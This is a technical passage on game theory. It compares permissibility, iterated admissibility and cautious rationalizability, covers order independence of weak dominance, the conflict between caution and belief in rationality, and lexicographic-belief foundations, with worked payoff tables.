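Cautious rationalizability starts with strict dominance, which removes E and d but not D. Once d is gone, U and D give Ann the same payoff against every strategy Bob has left, so the weak dominance round keeps D. It deletes r, because l gives Bob the same payoff as r against U and a higher one against D. The procedure ends with U and D for Ann and l for Bob.

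So Pearce's procedure can keep a strategy that is weakly dominated in the original game. Ann would strictly prefer U to D if she gave d any probability, but Pearce requires her to consider only the strategies that remain when caution is applied, and d has already been eliminated. Because D survives, Bob must give D some probability, which rules out r, a strategy the other two procedures keep.

The results for all three games are below, with the rationalizable strategies for comparison. Ann's strategies come before the semicolon and Bob's after it.

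| | Rationalizable | Permissible | Iteratively admissible | Cautiously rationalizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | U, M, D; L, R | U, M; L, R | U; L | U; L |
| **Game 2** | U, M; L, R | U, M; L, R | U, M; L | U, M; L |
| **Game 3** | U, D; l, r | U; l, r | U; l, r | U, D; l |

### Which results contain which

Every strategy that survives iterated admissibility is permissible. Both procedures delete the same strategies in the first round. Suppose that after some later round, every strategy left by iterated admissibility is also left by permissibility. If permissibility then deletes a strategy s because a mixture σ strictly dominates it, σ does better than s against every profile that permissibility has left. These include every profile that iterated admissibility has left, so iterated admissibility deletes s too if it hasn't already.

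The mixture σ might use strategies that iterated admissibility has already deleted, but surviving strategies can replace them. When a round deletes the weakly dominated strategies of a finite game, each deleted strategy has a substitute among the survivors, pure or mixed, that does at least as well against every combination of strategies the other players had before the deletion. This follows from a lemma that *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* (Apt, 2018) uses throughout. Substituting round by round turns σ into a mixture of surviving strategies that still does better than s in every remaining case. Iterated admissibility therefore deletes s too, if it has not done so already.

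The same reasoning shows that every permissible strategy is rationalizable. Every cautiously rationalizable strategy is also rationalizable, because Pearce's procedure starts from the set of rationalizable strategies and only deletes strategies from that set. All three procedures therefore refine rationalizability, and iterated admissibility also refines permissibility.

Cautious rationalizability has no such relation to either of the other two. In Game 3 it keeps D, which both of them delete, and deletes r, which both keep. The argument above fails here because it relies on strict dominance. If σ does better than s in every case, it still does so after some cases are removed, but if it does better in only one case and ties in the rest, removing that case ends the dominance.

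*Refinements of Rationalizability for Normal-Form Games* gives examples of strategies that are cautiously but not perfectly rationalizable, and of the reverse. Dekel and Fudenberg note that perfect rationalizability, a refinement that goes back to Bernheim, coincides with permissibility in two-player games.

Cautious rationalizability refines permissibility in any game that starts with no strictly dominated strategies. The opening strict phase then has no effect, so Pearce's procedure begins with the one weak round and the strict rounds that define permissibility, and may then delete more strategies. Game 1 is an example. Hammond mentions a variant that runs one round of weak dominance before Pearce's procedure, which guarantees a refinement of permissibility in every game. In Game 3, this variant deletes D in the first round and leaves U for Ann and l and r for Bob.

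### Why the order of deletion matters

Iterated admissibility and Pearce's procedure can both be seen as orders for deleting weakly dominated strategies in rounds until none remain. Iterated admissibility deletes every weakly dominated strategy in each round, while Pearce's procedure deletes the strictly dominated ones first. Permissibility, by contrast, can stop while weakly dominated strategies remain, as it does with R in Game 1.

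In a finite game, the order in which strictly dominated strategies are deleted does not affect the final game. Suppose two people start from the same game and delete different strictly dominated strategies. Each can then delete what the other did and reach the same game, because a strictly dominated strategy stays strictly dominated in the smaller game. If the strategy that dominated it has been deleted, whatever dominated that strategy also dominates this one. Apt combines this with a lemma that Newman published in 1942: if every sequence of steps must end, and any two different steps from the same point can be followed by steps that lead to a common point, then all sequences from the same starting point end in the same place.

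The same is true of deleting strategies that are never best responses, as *Order Independence and Rationalizability* shows for finite games. The order of deletions within Pearce's rationalizability steps is therefore harmless, and only the timing of the weak rounds can matter. (In infinite games even strict dominance can depend on the order. Much of the later work, according to *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (2025), has looked for conditions that rule this out.)

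Weak dominance does not carry over to smaller games in this way, and Game 3 has four possible endings as a result.

| First deletions | Later deletions | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| D, E and d | none | U; l, r |
| E and d | r | U, D; l |
| E | D, r and d | U; l |
| D | E, l and d | U; r |

The first row is iterated admissibility and the second is Pearce's procedure. In the third row, E is eliminated first. This makes r weakly dominated, and D is also weakly dominated because d remains, so r and D can be eliminated together. In the fourth row, D is eliminated first. Bob's l did better than r only against D, so r now weakly dominates l. Whether Bob is left with l, r or both depends on the order of elimination.

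The table also shows that deleting as much as possible in each round need not delete the most overall. Iterated admissibility leaves Bob two strategies, while deleting only E in the first round leaves him one. Apt's *Primer* gives another game that weak dominance reduces to a single outcome only if the first round keeps some of the weakly dominated strategies.

The choice of procedure can affect payoffs, even though both players get 1 in all four endings here. Suppose Bob's payoffs against D are 3 from l and 2 from r, instead of 1 and 0. He still ranks l and r as before in every row, and l still strictly dominates d, so all the deletions stay the same. Of the four orders, only Pearce's procedure allows Ann to play D and Bob to play l, which now gives Bob 3.

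### When the order does not matter

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, found a condition under which the order has no real effect. It is called *transference of decisionmaker indifference*. Take any two strategies s and s′ of one player i, and any profile t of the others' strategies. The condition is:

if u_i(s, t) = u_i(s′, t), then u_j(s, t) = u_j(s′, t) for every player j.

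Suppose that whenever a player's choice between two strategies makes no difference to that player, it makes no difference to anyone else. Then any two complete sequences of deletions end in the same game, apart from the names of strategies and the number of duplicates (strategies that give everyone the same payoffs as another strategy).

In Battigalli's two-by-two game, both players get 0 if they play Bottom and Right together, and 1 otherwise. The game meets the condition and shows why duplicates need an exception. If Bottom is deleted first, Left and Right tie and both stay. If Right is deleted first, Top and Bottom tie and both stay. Deleting Bottom and Right at the same time leaves only Top and Left. The surviving strategies differ, but every remaining outcome gives both players 1, and removing duplicates leaves each player with one strategy.

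The condition works because it makes the loss of a dominance relation harmless. Deleting one of Bob's strategies may remove the only case in which one of Ann's strategies did better than another, leaving the two tied in every remaining case. Under the condition, Bob is then indifferent between them too, so keeping the previously dominated one doesn't affect his choice. Game 3 violates the condition because, when Bob plays r, Ann gets 1 from either U or D, but Bob gets 1 from U and 0 from D. As a result, r is worse for him than l only because D is still present.

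Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, proves a more detailed result for dominance by pure strategies. Under the same condition, if someone deletes only some of the weakly dominated strategies in each of k rounds, at most k further rounds are enough to reach a game equivalent to the one that k rounds of iterated admissibility produce.

The definition of admissibility used here lets mixed strategies dominate too, so the theorem needs a version of the condition that covers mixtures. Apt's version applies to the game and to every smaller game made by deleting strategies. If a mixture does at least as well for a player as some pure strategy whatever the opponents play, it must either do strictly better against at least one combination of their strategies or give every player the same payoffs as the pure strategy. Cautious rationalizability and iterated admissibility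 agree up to duplicates in games that meet this condition, since both continue until no weakly dominated strategy is left.

Many games with a sequence of moves qualify. In the working-paper version of *Order Independence for Iterated Weak Dominance*, Marx and Swinkels note that their condition holds for the strategic form of any generic game tree, roughly one in which no player gets the same payoff at two different endings. In such a tree, if two of a player's strategies give that player the same payoff against the same opposing play, they must lead to the same ending, so each other player's payoff is also the same under both. Myerson's game is not generic in this sense. If Bob plans to exit, Ann gets 2 whether she stops or plays Go-Up, but Bob gets 0 in one case and 7 in the other.

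For games that fail the condition, Marx and Swinkels propose a more restrictive test, *nice weak dominance*. It deletes a weakly dominated strategy only if all the other players are indifferent between it and the dominating strategy whenever the player choosing it is. The order of these deletions doesn't matter, again up to duplicates, and the remaining strategies are an upper bound on those that can survive deletion by ordinary weak dominance in any order. In Game 1 the test deletes nothing, because when Bob plays L, Ann is indifferent between U and D but Bob is not. In Game 3 it deletes E, d and r, the same strategies as Pearce's procedure.

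The condition is sufficient for order independence but not necessary. Games 1 and 2 both violate it, yet each has only one weakly dominated strategy at every stage, so the strategies can be eliminated in only one order.

The condition also doesn't make permissibility agree with the other two procedures. In the outside-option game from Hammond, Ann and Bob always get the same payoff, so any indifference is shared. Iterated admissibility and cautious rationalizability both select Up and Left. Permissibility deletes only Down. Left then dominates Right weakly but not strictly, so permissibility still allows Ann to stay away and Bob to plan on Right.

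## Why does caution conflict with believing that others are rational?

Rational players who commonly believe in one another's rationality play strategies that survive iterated strict dominance. For weak dominance, *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge* (Samuelson 1991, final version 1992) shows that common knowledge that all players avoid weakly dominated strategies is not equivalent to iterated admissibility, although some writers had treated the two as equivalent. Samuelson was troubled that players first treat every strategy of the others as possible, use this to delete some of their own, and then become certain that the others will not play some of the strategies on which those deletions relied.

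### The clash in one small game

Battigalli's two-by-two game shows the problem. Both players get 1 unless Ann plays Bottom and Bob plays Right, in which case both get 0. Let ε be the probability Ann gives to Right. Top is worth 1 to her and Bottom is worth 1 − ε, so she plays Top if ε is positive. Likewise, Bob plays Left if he gives Bottom positive probability.

Suppose Ann is certain that Bob holds a full-support belief and plays a best response to it. Then she is certain that he plays Left, so ε = 0. But if she is cautious, ε > 0, and no single probability distribution satisfies both conditions. This is known as the inclusion-exclusion problem, because Ann has to include Right as something Bob might do and also exclude it as something a cautious Bob would never do. If she excludes it, Top and Bottom are both worth 1, and she has no reason to avoid Bottom.

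### Being cautious, believing in caution, believing in rationality

The clash needs three separate claims about Ann.

- **She is cautious.** Her belief gives every strategy of Bob's positive probability.
- **She believes Bob is cautious.** She is certain that his belief gives every strategy of hers positive probability.
- **She believes Bob is rational.** She is certain that he plays a best response to his belief, whatever that belief is.

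Belief in Bob's caution concerns only his beliefs, so by itself it rules out none of his strategies. Belief in his rationality rules out only his strictly dominated strategies, since every other strategy is a best response to some belief. Together, the two beliefs rule out all his weakly dominated strategies. The definitions therefore determine which combinations of these conditions a single probability measure can satisfy.

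| Combination | When it is possible |
|---|---|
| Ann is cautious and believes Bob is cautious | In every game |
| Ann is cautious and believes Bob is rational | If Bob has no strictly dominated strategy |
| Ann believes Bob is cautious and rational | In every game |
| All three claims | If Bob has no weakly dominated strategy |

In Battigalli's game, any two of the claims can hold together. If Ann is cautious and believes Bob is cautious, she can explain his playing Right as a failure to maximise. If she is cautious and believes he is rational, she can explain it by supposing that he is certain of Top, which makes Right as good for him as Left. If she believes he is both cautious and rational, she is certain he will play Left, so she is not cautious. If Bob reasons about her in the same way, each wrongly believes that the other is cautious.

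Dekel and Gul argue more broadly, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, that caution is inconsistent with common certainty of rationality, because a player with full-support beliefs cannot be certain of anything about the others' strategies. This is true when some strategy is strictly dominated, but these types show that it is too strong for Battigalli's game.

| Type | Belief |
|---|---|
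| Ann's a₁ | 0.9 on Left and b₁, 0.1 on Right and b₂ |
| Ann's a₂ | certain of Left and b₁ |
| Bob's b₁ | 0.9 on Top and a₁, 0.1 on Bottom and a₂ |
| Bob's b₂ | certain of Top and a₁ |

Every strategy-type pair that appears in these beliefs is rational in the ordinary sense. For example, Right is a best response for b₂. The players therefore have common belief in rationality, and if the actual types are a₁ and b₁, both players are also cautious. But neither is certain that the other is cautious, since each gives probability 0.1 to a type that is not.

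Brandenburger and colleagues argue that a player who treats everything as possible should have this sort of doubt. If Ann's caution covers Bob's attitudes as well as his strategies, she must give some weight to the possibility that he is incautious. She then cannot be certain of his caution in any game, even one without dominated strategies.

### A game in which admissibility cannot be common knowledge

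Samuelson's own model uses a set of possible worlds and no probabilities. At each world, each player has a *choice set*, the strategies that player might choose. A player at a given world knows whatever is true in every world they cannot tell apart from it. Players always know their own choice sets.

Whether Ann applies admissibility at a world depends on the strategies in Bob's choice sets at any of the worlds she considers possible. She applies it if her own choice set contains exactly those of her original strategies that are not weakly dominated against these strategies of Bob's. Admissibility is common knowledge if both players apply it, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on.

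In the simplest case, both players know each other's choice sets. Each player's set must then contain exactly the strategies that are admissible given the other's set. Samuelson calls two such sets a *consistent pair*. Any consistent pair is enough to build a model in which admissibility is common knowledge. Battigalli's game has two consistent pairs, but the following game has none.

| | L | R |
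|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

T weakly dominates B, since the two tie against L and T is better against R. Bob prefers L against T and R against B. Try each choice set he might have:

- If it is {L}, Ann's two strategies tie and her set is {T, B}. Both of Bob's strategies are then admissible, so his set should have been {L, R}.
- If it is {R} or {L, R}, Ann's set is {T}. Bob's only admissible strategy is then L, so his set should have been {L}.

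Uncertainty about choice sets doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose that at some world Ann's set is {T, B}. She must then know that Bob's set is {L}, because otherwise T would dominate B. But her set is the same at every world she considers possible, so at each of those worlds Bob cannot rule out that she chooses from {T, B}. Both L and R are then admissible for him, which contradicts what she knows. So her set must be {T} at every world. Bob knows this, so his set is {L} at every world. But Ann knows that too, so her set should be {T, B}. Samuelson concludes that in this game one cannot assume common knowledge of admissibility without contradiction.

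In terms of probabilities, Ann can satisfy all three claims in this game because neither of Bob's strategies is weakly dominated, but Bob cannot because Ann's strategy B is weakly dominated. Ann faces the same conflict once she also considers Bob's beliefs about her. If she is certain that Bob is rational and that he is certain she is cautious and rational, then she is certain that he expects T and plays L. She therefore gives his other strategy zero probability, which means she is not cautious.

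### Games with more than one answer

In other games, common knowledge of admissibility is possible but doesn't determine what the players may choose. In Samuelson's example, each player ranks strategies as in Battigalli's game, but the payoffs differ.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The consistent pairs are again {T, B} with {L} and {T} with {L, R}. In the first, Ann is sure to get 3 and Bob may get 3 or 1; in the second, Bob is sure to get 3 and Ann may get 3 or 1. Neither is the obvious pair, {T} with {L}, even though T and L are the players' only undominated strategies in the original game.

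The obvious answer can still occur if the players don't know each other's choice sets. Samuelson builds a model with three worlds:

| World | Ann's set | Bob's set | Ann also considers possible | Bob also considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T, B | L | none | world 2 |
| 2 | T | L | world 3 | world 1 |
| 3 | T | L, R | world 2 | none |

At world 2, Ann thinks Bob might choose from {L, R}, so she guards against R and keeps only T. Bob thinks Ann might choose from {T, B}, so he keeps only L. Admissibility is common knowledge at all three worlds. But if Ann learned at world 2 that Bob's set was {L}, B would become admissible for her again.

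Samuelson considers several rules for choosing among consistent pairs and finds none that works in general. The union of the two pairs above would include all of both players' strategies, even the dominated ones. The intersection of the consistent pairs can be empty, as it is when two players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, because each way of matching is a consistent pair on its own. More generally, any Nash equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by switching is a consistent pair.

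### Why the result is not iterated admissibility

In the matching game, iterated admissibility deletes no strategies, while common knowledge of admissibility allows each player's choice set to contain a single strategy. The two ideas differ in the opposite direction in the next game.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 5 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **M** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, −1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

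Iterated admissibility first deletes M, which T weakly dominates. Once M is gone, C strictly dominates R, so R is deleted. T then weakly dominates B, so B is deleted. Finally, L strictly dominates C, and deleting C leaves only T and L.

The only consistent pair is {T, M} with {L}. T is better than M only against C and R, so once Ann knows that Bob will play neither, T and M both give her 3. Bob still has reason to avoid R, because L gives him the same payoff against M and a higher one against T. He gets 5 if Ann plays T but only 1 if she plays M. Iterated admissibility still excludes M after the reason for deleting it no longer holds, whereas common knowledge of admissibility allows it.

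Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, defend iterated admissibility against this kind of result. They require players to give every strategy positive probability only at the start of deliberation. Players then eliminate strategies round by round through common reasoning about admissibility. In Samuelson's inconsistent game, this leaves only T and L, without contradiction.

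Hillas and Samet (2020), in *Dominance rationality*, explain what is wrong with that argument, using a game in which the players rank their strategies in the same way. Deleting B is justified only if Ann does not exclude R, but the argument concludes that she knows Bob will play L. Strict dominance avoids this problem because a strictly dominated strategy stays dominated when some of the opponent's strategies are deleted. Weak dominance may not persist after such deletions, so Bicchieri and Schulte's procedure needs a further premise, that a strategy once rejected stays rejected. Pearce builds a similar restriction into his procedure, and Hammond proves that in that procedure the restriction only breaks ties. But Ann's final belief leaves T and B tied and gives her no reason to break the tie in favour of T.

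### How much depends on choice sets?

Samuelson recognises that the inconsistency he finds depends on requiring choice sets to contain *every* admissible strategy. If players could leave some out, {T} and {L} would be acceptable in the inconsistent game, since T is admissible against L and L against T. He rejects this because admissibility would then give no reason for leaving out B, and he wants to know what admissibility alone implies. Some games would have several answers even under the weaker requirement.

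His reply makes sense for a theory that recommends sets of strategies, but a player chooses only one. Pacuit and Roy (2025) observe in *Notes to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* that assigning sets of actions to states is important for Samuelson's main results. Hillas and Samet instead assign one strategy per player to each state and require only that no player choose a strategy that is weakly dominated given what that player knows. This requirement can be common knowledge without contradiction.

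Hillas and Samet avoid the contradiction in the inconsistent game by asking players to guard only against what they have not ruled out. This requirement excludes B with R, because if Bob is playing R, Ann cannot know that he isn't, and she should play T. Bob would then know that Ann plays T and would do better with L, so T with R is excluded too. That leaves T with L and B with L. But if Ann plays B, she must know that Bob will play L, so she has ruled out R and is not cautious in the full-support sense. Changing from choice sets to single strategies does not remove the clash in probabilities for a player who must hold a full-support belief.

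### Is one measure doing two jobs?

One could object that the conflict comes from a poor representation of belief. Ann can think Right possible but not at all likely, yet a single probability measure assigns zero both to events like this and to events she thinks impossible. If probability zero means "impossible", she cannot dismiss Right as a serious prospect and still take precautions against it.

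Dekel and Gul's treatment of sequential games supports the objection. They distinguish knowing something from being certain of it, where being certain means giving it probability one. Their *weak caution* lets Ann be certain that Bob will play Left without knowing it, so she must still plan sensibly for surprises. Weak caution is compatible with common certainty of rationality.

But a second measure isn't always necessary. If Ann only has to be 99 per cent sure that Bob is cautious and rational, she can give Right a probability of 0.01 and play Top. In the probabilistic model, the conflict requires certainty as well as a single measure. Probabilities can't be the whole explanation, though, because Samuelson reaches a contradiction without them. In his model as in the probabilistic one, a single set of strategies represents both what Ann guards against and what she expects of a rational opponent.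 In Samuelson's model, this set contains the strategies she has not ruled out, and in the probabilistic model it contains those to which she gives positive probability.

The objection is therefore right that "possible" and "likely" need separate treatment, but separating them doesn't determine what the players will do. If Bob keeps unlikely strategies in mind, he still has to decide which of them are more likely than others. In the second of Asheim and Dufwenberg's games, his choice between L and R depends on whether he thinks D is less likely than M.

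Later work has approached this conflict in several ways. Dekel and Gul report that Tilman Börgers weakens certainty to high probability, while Brandenburger and colleagues rank hypotheses lexicographically. Another approach is to describe uncertainty with several probability measures at once. Asheim and Dufwenberg eliminate sets of strategies instead of individual strategies, and Cubitt and Sugden replace iterated weak dominance with another procedure.

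## What must players believe for permissible strategies to result?

Quite different models of doubt all lead to permissibility, which includes a single round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies. In each model, a player mainly expects the others to be cautious and rational but does not rule out anything else they might do.

In Game 1, permissibility keeps Bob's strategy R, but iterated admissibility deletes it. Bob gets 1 from L if Ann plays U or M, 1 from R if she plays U or D, and 0 otherwise. If his belief about Ann's strategy is μ, his expected payoff from L exceeds that from R by μ(M) − μ(D), so R is better when he gives D more weight than M. The question is whether he may do so even though D is weakly dominated and no cautious and rational Ann would play it.

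### Doubts about payoffs

Dekel and Fudenberg assume that players follow iterated admissibility but are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. Before play, chance draws each player's type, which in this model determines that player's payoffs. A "sane" type has the payoffs of the original game, while a "crazy" type can have different ones. All players know their own payoffs and learn nothing about anyone else's. Dekel and Fudenberg call this larger game an *elaboration* of the original. A sequence of elaborations converges to the original game if the probability that every player is sane approaches one, while the payoffs and the number of types stay bounded.

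One theorem is that a profile is permissible if and only if it is the limit of profiles that survive iterated admissibility in some sequence of elaborations that converges to the original game.

R survives in Game 1 if there is a 1 per cent chance that Ann is crazy and indifferent among all her strategies. No strategy is weakly dominated for a crazy Ann, so no round of deletion removes D for her. Bob might expect a sane Ann to play U with probability 0.999 and M with probability 0.001, and a crazy Ann to play D with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.1 each. Overall, D has probability 0.008 and M about 0.002, so R is his best response. This belief gives positive probability to every strategy that remains for either type of Ann, so R survives every round. M also survives for a sane Ann, because she may expect Bob to play R.

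The general proof uses the same idea. A permissible strategy s is admissible, so it is a best response to some full-support belief ν. It has also survived the rounds of strict dominance, so it is a best response to some belief π over the others' surviving strategies. Since expected payoffs are averages, s is also a best response to the mixed belief (1 − r)π + rν for every r between 0 and 1. Dekel and Fudenberg build an elaboration in which sane opponents account for nearly all of π and crazy opponents for the rest of the mixture.

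A sane player in an elaboration begins with a full-support belief, so the first round removes every strategy that is weakly dominated in the original game. From the second round on, she is almost sure that the others are sane and have made the same deletions. As her doubt shrinks to zero, her belief concentrates on the strategies they have left, but in the limit it may give some of them zero probability. A best response to such a belief can't be strictly dominated in the remaining game, but it can be weakly dominated.

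Even the single round of weak dominance depends on players knowing their own payoffs. Dekel and Fudenberg note that if another player could know more about Ann's payoffs than she does, the same analysis would justify only iterated strict dominance.

They also apply permissibility to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better in a single round but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Iterated admissibility leads to defection in every round. With three rounds, the first deletion removes every plan that cooperates in the last round. A plan to cooperate in the second round only if the other player cooperated in the first is now weakly but not strictly dominated, because it makes no difference against someone who defects in the first round. Permissibility keeps this plan, and a player who expects it may have a reason to cooperate in the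 first round.

### Almost common belief in caution and rationality

Uncertainty about payoffs is only one possible source of doubt. Dekel and Gul observe that irrationality in these models cannot be told apart from having different payoffs. In *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, Börgers (1994) directly assumes that players maximise expected payoff and hold full-support beliefs, and that both facts are approximately common knowledge. He proves that players satisfy these assumptions if and only if they choose permissible strategies.

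Dekel and Gul state the approximation using a probability q slightly below one. An event is *common q-belief* if everyone assigns it probability at least q, everyone assigns probability at least q to the event that everyone does so, and so on. For each finite game, there is a q below one such that players choose permissible strategies whenever their payoffs, caution and rationality are common q-belief.

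A cautious and rational player avoids weakly dominated strategies. Each player then believes with probability at least q that the others avoid them too. Suppose a mixed strategy σ earns at least δ more than s against every profile of the others' remaining strategies, and at most K less than s against every other profile. Then σ's expected payoff exceeds that of s by at least qδ − (1 − q)K, which is positive if q exceeds K/(K + δ), so a player with such a belief will not choose s. The same argument applies to each later round of elimination, and because there are finitely many rounds and strategies, one value of q is high enough for all of them.

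For weak dominance, no such value exists. If σ and s tie against most of the remaining strategies, δ is zero there, and even a tiny probability on a deleted strategy can determine which is better. In Game 1, Bob can be 99.9 per cent sure that Ann is cautious and rational, expect her to play U if she is, and still choose R because of the remaining 0.1 per cent.

How large q must be depends on the payoffs. In Hammond's game of Stop and Continue, Ann gets 2 if she stops. If she continues, she gets 1 if Bob grabs and 3 if he shares. A cautious Bob grabs, and Ann stops if she gives Grab a probability above ½. If sharing would give her 1,001 instead of 3, that probability must be above 0.999. Dekel and Siniscalchi find this dependence unappealing because the assumption about the players' beliefs has to be tailored to the game.

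They also describe a variant, based on work by Schuhmacher, in which the doubt comes from players' behaviour. Each player chooses a mixed strategy that gives probability at most ε to any strategy that is not a best response. In Battigalli's two-by-two game, for example, Ann can play Top with probability 0.99 and Bottom with probability 0.01 while Bob does the same with Left and Right. Each can then be certain of the other's mixed strategy and still hold a full-support belief. If ε is small enough and players have full-support beliefs and common belief in this almost rational behaviour, the strategies they may choose with probability above ε are the permissible ones. The bound on ε, like the bound on q, depends on the game.

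The approximation is less robust in Bayesian games, where players are also uncertain about facts that affect payoffs. Frick and Romm argue in *Rational behavior under correlated uncertainty* that the result in these games is very sensitive to how one models the added uncertainty.

### Rational play as the primary hypothesis

Brandenburger (1992), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Iterated Admissibility*, uses LPSs and so needs no threshold. Catonini and De Vito (2016), in *Weak Belief and Permissibility*, give his definition for two players. Let S⁰ contain all strategies of both players. A player's strategy belongs to Sᵏ⁺¹ if it is lexicographically best under some LPS (p₁, …, pₙ) over the other player's strategies that meets two conditions:

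- every strategy of the other player has positive probability under at least one of the measures;
- p₁ gives probability one to the other player's strategies in Sᵏ.

Brandenburger called a strategy permissible if it belongs to Sᵏ for every k. He proved that S¹ is the set of admissible strategies and that each later step removes exactly the strictly dominated ones, so the permissible strategies are those that survive Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure.

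The proof again combines two beliefs. If s is best under an LPS of this kind, it is admissible because the LPS has full support. It must also be a best response to p₁ alone, so nothing strictly dominates it against Sᵏ. Conversely, a strategy that survives the deletions is a best response to some π over Sᵏ and to some full-support ν. It is then best under the two-level list (π, ν), because no alternative does better under either belief. Brandenburger lists π before ν, whereas Dekel and Fudenberg had to mix the same two beliefs in proportions that depend on the elaboration.

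(The deletion procedure compares s only with surviving strategies. As in Pearce's procedure, this never leaves a player with a second-best strategy, because for any π over Sᵏ some strategy is best under (π, ν), and by definition it survives.)

Brandenburger and colleagues restate the assumption in terms of types. They number the measures in an LPS from zero, so *belief at level 0* in an event means that the primary hypothesis gives it probability one. They then define a *weak best-response set* as a set Q of strategies for Ann together with a set Q′ for Bob such that

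- every strategy in either set is admissible in the whole game;
- no strategy of Ann's strictly dominates a member of Q against Q′, even as part of a mixture, and likewise for Bob's strategies against Q.

In Game 1, the weak best-response sets include {U} with {L}, {U} with {L, R}, and {U, M} with {L, R}. {M} with {R} is not one, because L gives Bob a higher payoff than R against M. Every weak best-response set lies inside the set of permissible strategies, because its members are admissible and a strategy that is strictly dominated against a set of opposing strategies is also strictly dominated against any subset. The permissible strategies form the largest such set.

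In any type structure, the strategies consistent with rationality and common belief at level 0 of rationality form a weak best-response set. As with rationalizability, a small structure can yield fewer strategies. For example, if each player has only one type, Ann's primary hypothesis may be L and her secondary one R, while Bob ranks U first, M second and D third. Only U and L are then rational.

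Brandenburger and colleagues give a weaker converse. For every weak best-response set, there is a type structure whose rational strategies include the set, possibly along with others. Suppose Ann has two strategies that always give her the same payoff. A weak best-response set may contain only one of them, but if one is rational for a type, the other is too.

### Weak belief

Brandenburger and colleagues knew of no corresponding theorem for complete type structures. Catonini and De Vito (2020), in *Weak belief and permissibility*, prove one for the *universal* type structure, which represents every hierarchy of lexicographic beliefs. They also solve the problem with the converse by showing that, in an arbitrary type structure, the same assumptions yield exactly the *full* weak best-response sets. Dekel and Siniscalchi's parallel probabilistic definition of "full" requires each strategy to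 have a supporting belief whose other best responses also belong to the set.

A type *weakly believes* an event E if p₁(E) = 1. Catonini and De Vito justify this definition with a pair of bets. The first pays x if E occurs and y if it doesn't, where x is greater than y. The second pays y if E occurs and z if it doesn't. Someone who weakly believes E prefers the first bet however large z is, because under p₁ the first is worth x and the second only y, so the comparison never reaches the lower levels. If p₁ gave not-E any positive probability, a large enough z compared with x could reverse the preference.

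This requirement applies to E as a whole, not to each part of it. Suppose Bob's primary hypothesis is that Ann will play U, his secondary one is that she will play D, and his third is that she will play M. He weakly believes that she will play U or M, although he considers M less likely than D. Weak belief is also *monotone*, meaning that anyone who weakly believes an event weakly believes every event that contains it.

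Catonini and De Vito assume *cautious rationality and common weak belief of cautious rationality*, where caution again covers only the other player's strategies. Each player is cautious and rational, weakly believes that the other is too, weakly believes that the other both is cautious and rational and weakly believes the same of them, and so on. In the universal structure, the strategies consistent with this assumption are exactly the permissible ones.

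The proof in the 2016 version has one part for finite orders of belief and another for all orders together. For finite orders, any complete type structure is enough. Each strategy s in Sᵏ⁺¹ is supported by an LPS over the opponent's strategies whose primary measure puts positive probability only on strategies in Sᵏ. By the previous step, each of these is consistent with k − 1 orders of weak belief for some type. Pairing each of them with such a type, and the opponent's other strategies with any type, gives an LPS over strategy–type pairs. Completeness guarantees that some type holds this LPS. That type weakly believes the required event of the previous order and, by monotonicity, all the weaker ones before it.

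This argument might use a different type at each order, so it does not show that a single type satisfies all the orders. To show that one does, Catonini and De Vito build a finite type structure with one type for each strategy. The type for a permissible strategy satisfies every order of weak belief because its primary hypothesis includes only permissible strategies, each paired with its own type. The finite structure maps into the universal one without changing players' beliefs about strategies or about each other, so the same strategies are possible there.

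In Game 1, four types are enough.

| Type | Primary | Secondary | Third | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's a₁** | L, b₁ | R, b₂ | | U |
| **Ann's a₂** | R, b₂ | L, b₁ | | M |
| **Bob's b₁** | M, a₂ | U, a₁ | D, a₁ | L |
| **Bob's b₂** | U, a₁ | D, a₁ | M, a₂ | R |

Every primary hypothesis pairs a type with that type's best strategy, so each type weakly believes that the other player is cautious and rational, and this is true at every order of belief. All four permissible strategies occur.

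Every type in the table is also cautious. The players therefore believe in each other's caution at all levels of their LPSs, believe that the other does so, and so on. Type b₂ treats D as a serious possibility only because Ann might fail to choose her best strategy, not because she might have ruled out one of Bob's strategies. In every two-player game, all types can be cautious, because Catonini and De Vito's finite construction leaves open the beliefs of the types attached to weakly dominated strategies, so one can give those types full-support LPSs too. Making caution transparent therefore removes no permissible strategy. This works because caution requires Ann to consider all of Bob's strategies but not all of his types, so she can be cautious and still be certain that his type is cautious.

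### Some survivor or every survivor?

All these assumptions restrict only the main part of a player's belief, but a second round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies would require restricting the rest too. In Game 1, L and R tie against U, so if Bob mainly expects U, the rest of his belief determines which he prefers. In Dekel and Fudenberg, the rest comes from the possibility that Ann is crazy; in Börgers, from the small probability that she is incautious or irrational; and in Brandenburger, from the lower levels of an LPS. In each case, Bob can give D more weight than M.

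Asheim and Dufwenberg trace the difference to how a player ranks deleted strategies. Brandenburger requires each deleted strategy to be infinitely less likely than *some* surviving strategy. This is equivalent to requiring p₁ to give probability one to the survivors, since a deleted strategy then first appears at a later level than any survivor that p₁ includes. *Lexicographic rationalizability*, which Stahl introduced in 1995, requires that after each round, each deleted strategy be infinitely less likely than *every* strategy that remains. Stahl showed that a strategy survives iterated admissibility if and only if it is best under some full-support LPS that meets this requirement.

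Two LPSs for Bob in Game 1 show the difference. Each level gives probability one to a single strategy of Ann's.

| Bob's ranking of Ann's strategies | Payoffs from L | Payoffs from R | Bob's choice | D below some survivor? | D below every survivor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U, then D, then M** | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | R | Yes | No |
| **U, then M, then D** | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | L | Yes | Yes |

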